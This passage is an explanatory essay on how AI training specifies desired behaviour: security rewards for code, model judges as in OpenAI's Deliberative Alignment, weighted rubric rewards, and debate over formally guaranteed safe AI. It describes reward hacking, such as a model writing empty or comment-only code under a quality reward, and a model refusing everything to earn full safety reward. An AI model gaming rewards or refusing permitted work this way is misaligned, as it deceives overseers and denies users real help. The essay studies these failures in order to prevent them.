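The obvious remedy is to specify the missing behaviour and reward it too. The results for unanswerable problems and calibration show that this can work. For code, *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) describes REAL, a system that combines unit tests with a program that looks for security and maintenance problems. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) keeps REAL's unit tests but replaces the security check with actual attacks prepared in advance. The model loses the security reward only if one of these attacks succeeds against its program.

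An added requirement can also displace the original one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes an experiment in which a reward for quality alone led a model to write empty code or nothing but comments. An empty program has no bugs or security holes, so *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) penalises secure programs that are much shorter than expected or differ too much in structure from a reference. The penalty prevents the empty solution but could also discourage a model from finding a simpler secure design.

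### Written rules and model judges

Rules such as "explain the danger without giving instructions" are too vague for a conventional program to check, but a language model can apply them. OpenAI did this in *Deliberative Alignment*, published in December 2024. It describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to follow written safety policies:

1. A model received a user's request together with the relevant policy, reasoned about how the policy applied, and answered.
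2. A second model, which also had the policy, scored the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI kept the examples with high scores.
3. OpenAI deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the remaining text, so the model learned to recall and apply the policy without seeing it.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the second model's score served as a reward. It could see only the answer, so that training wouldn't encourage reasoning that merely looked good to the judge.

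The first three steps produce a verifier-filtered dataset, with the policy as the specification and a language model as the verifier. The deletion in step 3 relies on the same effect as the reward-hacking experiment, where GPT-4o-mini kept some of the behaviour that a deleted instruction had encouraged. OpenAI, however, used the effect to teach behaviour it wanted. It reported that the models became harder to trick into breaking the rules and refused fewer harmless requests.

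*Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a verifiable reward for safety: a safety verifier judges the model's final answer, and the model gets 1 only if the answer is safe and meets a condition against refusing. Without the second condition, a model could get full reward by refusing everything, just as an empty program can get a perfect score for security. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), Qwen3-8B refused more high-risk requests after reinforcement learning for safety than after fine-tuning on safety examples, and its reasoning didn't suffer.

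Rubrics extend the idea to individual questions. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one task, each with a weight, and a judge decides which of them an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards*, published in 2025 by Gunjal and colleagues, uses this as one form of reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for explaining possible causes and 2 for plain language. An answer that explains the causes clearly but never mentions emergency care scores 0.5. An answer that advises emergency care in dense medical jargon and explains nothing also scores 0.5. The formula lets good style make up for dangerous advice unless the designers foresee the problem and make emergency care compulsory.

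Written rules and rubrics can cover tone, tact, medical advice and many other things that a test suite can't. But they give a much weaker guarantee, because a pass means only that an error-prone language model approved the answer. Any behaviour the criteria leave out is still unstated.

### Can anyone specify safety formally?

Some researchers want both broad coverage and a strong guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems build a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification that defines which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The proof could be probabilistic, for example showing that the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below one in a million.

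Yang and colleagues checked driving instructions with the same three parts on a small scale: a model of a junction, 15 traffic rules and a model checker. Their work also illustrates the main objection. A left turn on a green arrow passed the check because the model seems to have left out drivers who run red lights.

Andrew Dickson made this objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2024. He argued that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world, and that guarantees about the world will hold at best for rough approximations of it over short periods. Critics also doubt that anyone can define harm precisely enough. It is unclear, for example, how a rule against injuring people should apply to surgery, contact sports, or a true statement that ruins someone's career.

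Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replied to several critics in January 2025 that the approach doesn't require a perfect model of everything. She argued that developers can start with limited uses and include their uncertainty in the model, so that a guarantee holds across many possible worlds. The model of the junction, for instance, could allow a car to arrive from any direction at any moment.

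This reply works only to a point. If the model allows a car to arrive without warning at any time, perhaps the only driving plan that a verifier can prove safe is to stay parked. A more realistic model would need an estimate of how often drivers run red lights, which a proof can't supply. Suppose the proof limits the risk of harm to one in a million when the model is right, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 5%, and a stronger proof from a better automated prover would hardly reduce it.

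The proposal is most convincing where engineers already know what to forbid. For the program that unpacks archives, they could require that every file it writes ends up inside the chosen folder. A tool such as Dafny could prove this for every archive, which testing with a finite set of attacks cannot do. But the proof would depend on a model of the file system. Many systems allow symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that lead to another. If the model leaves them out, a malicious archive can make the program create such a link and then write through it to a file outside the chosen folder, even though the proof is valid.
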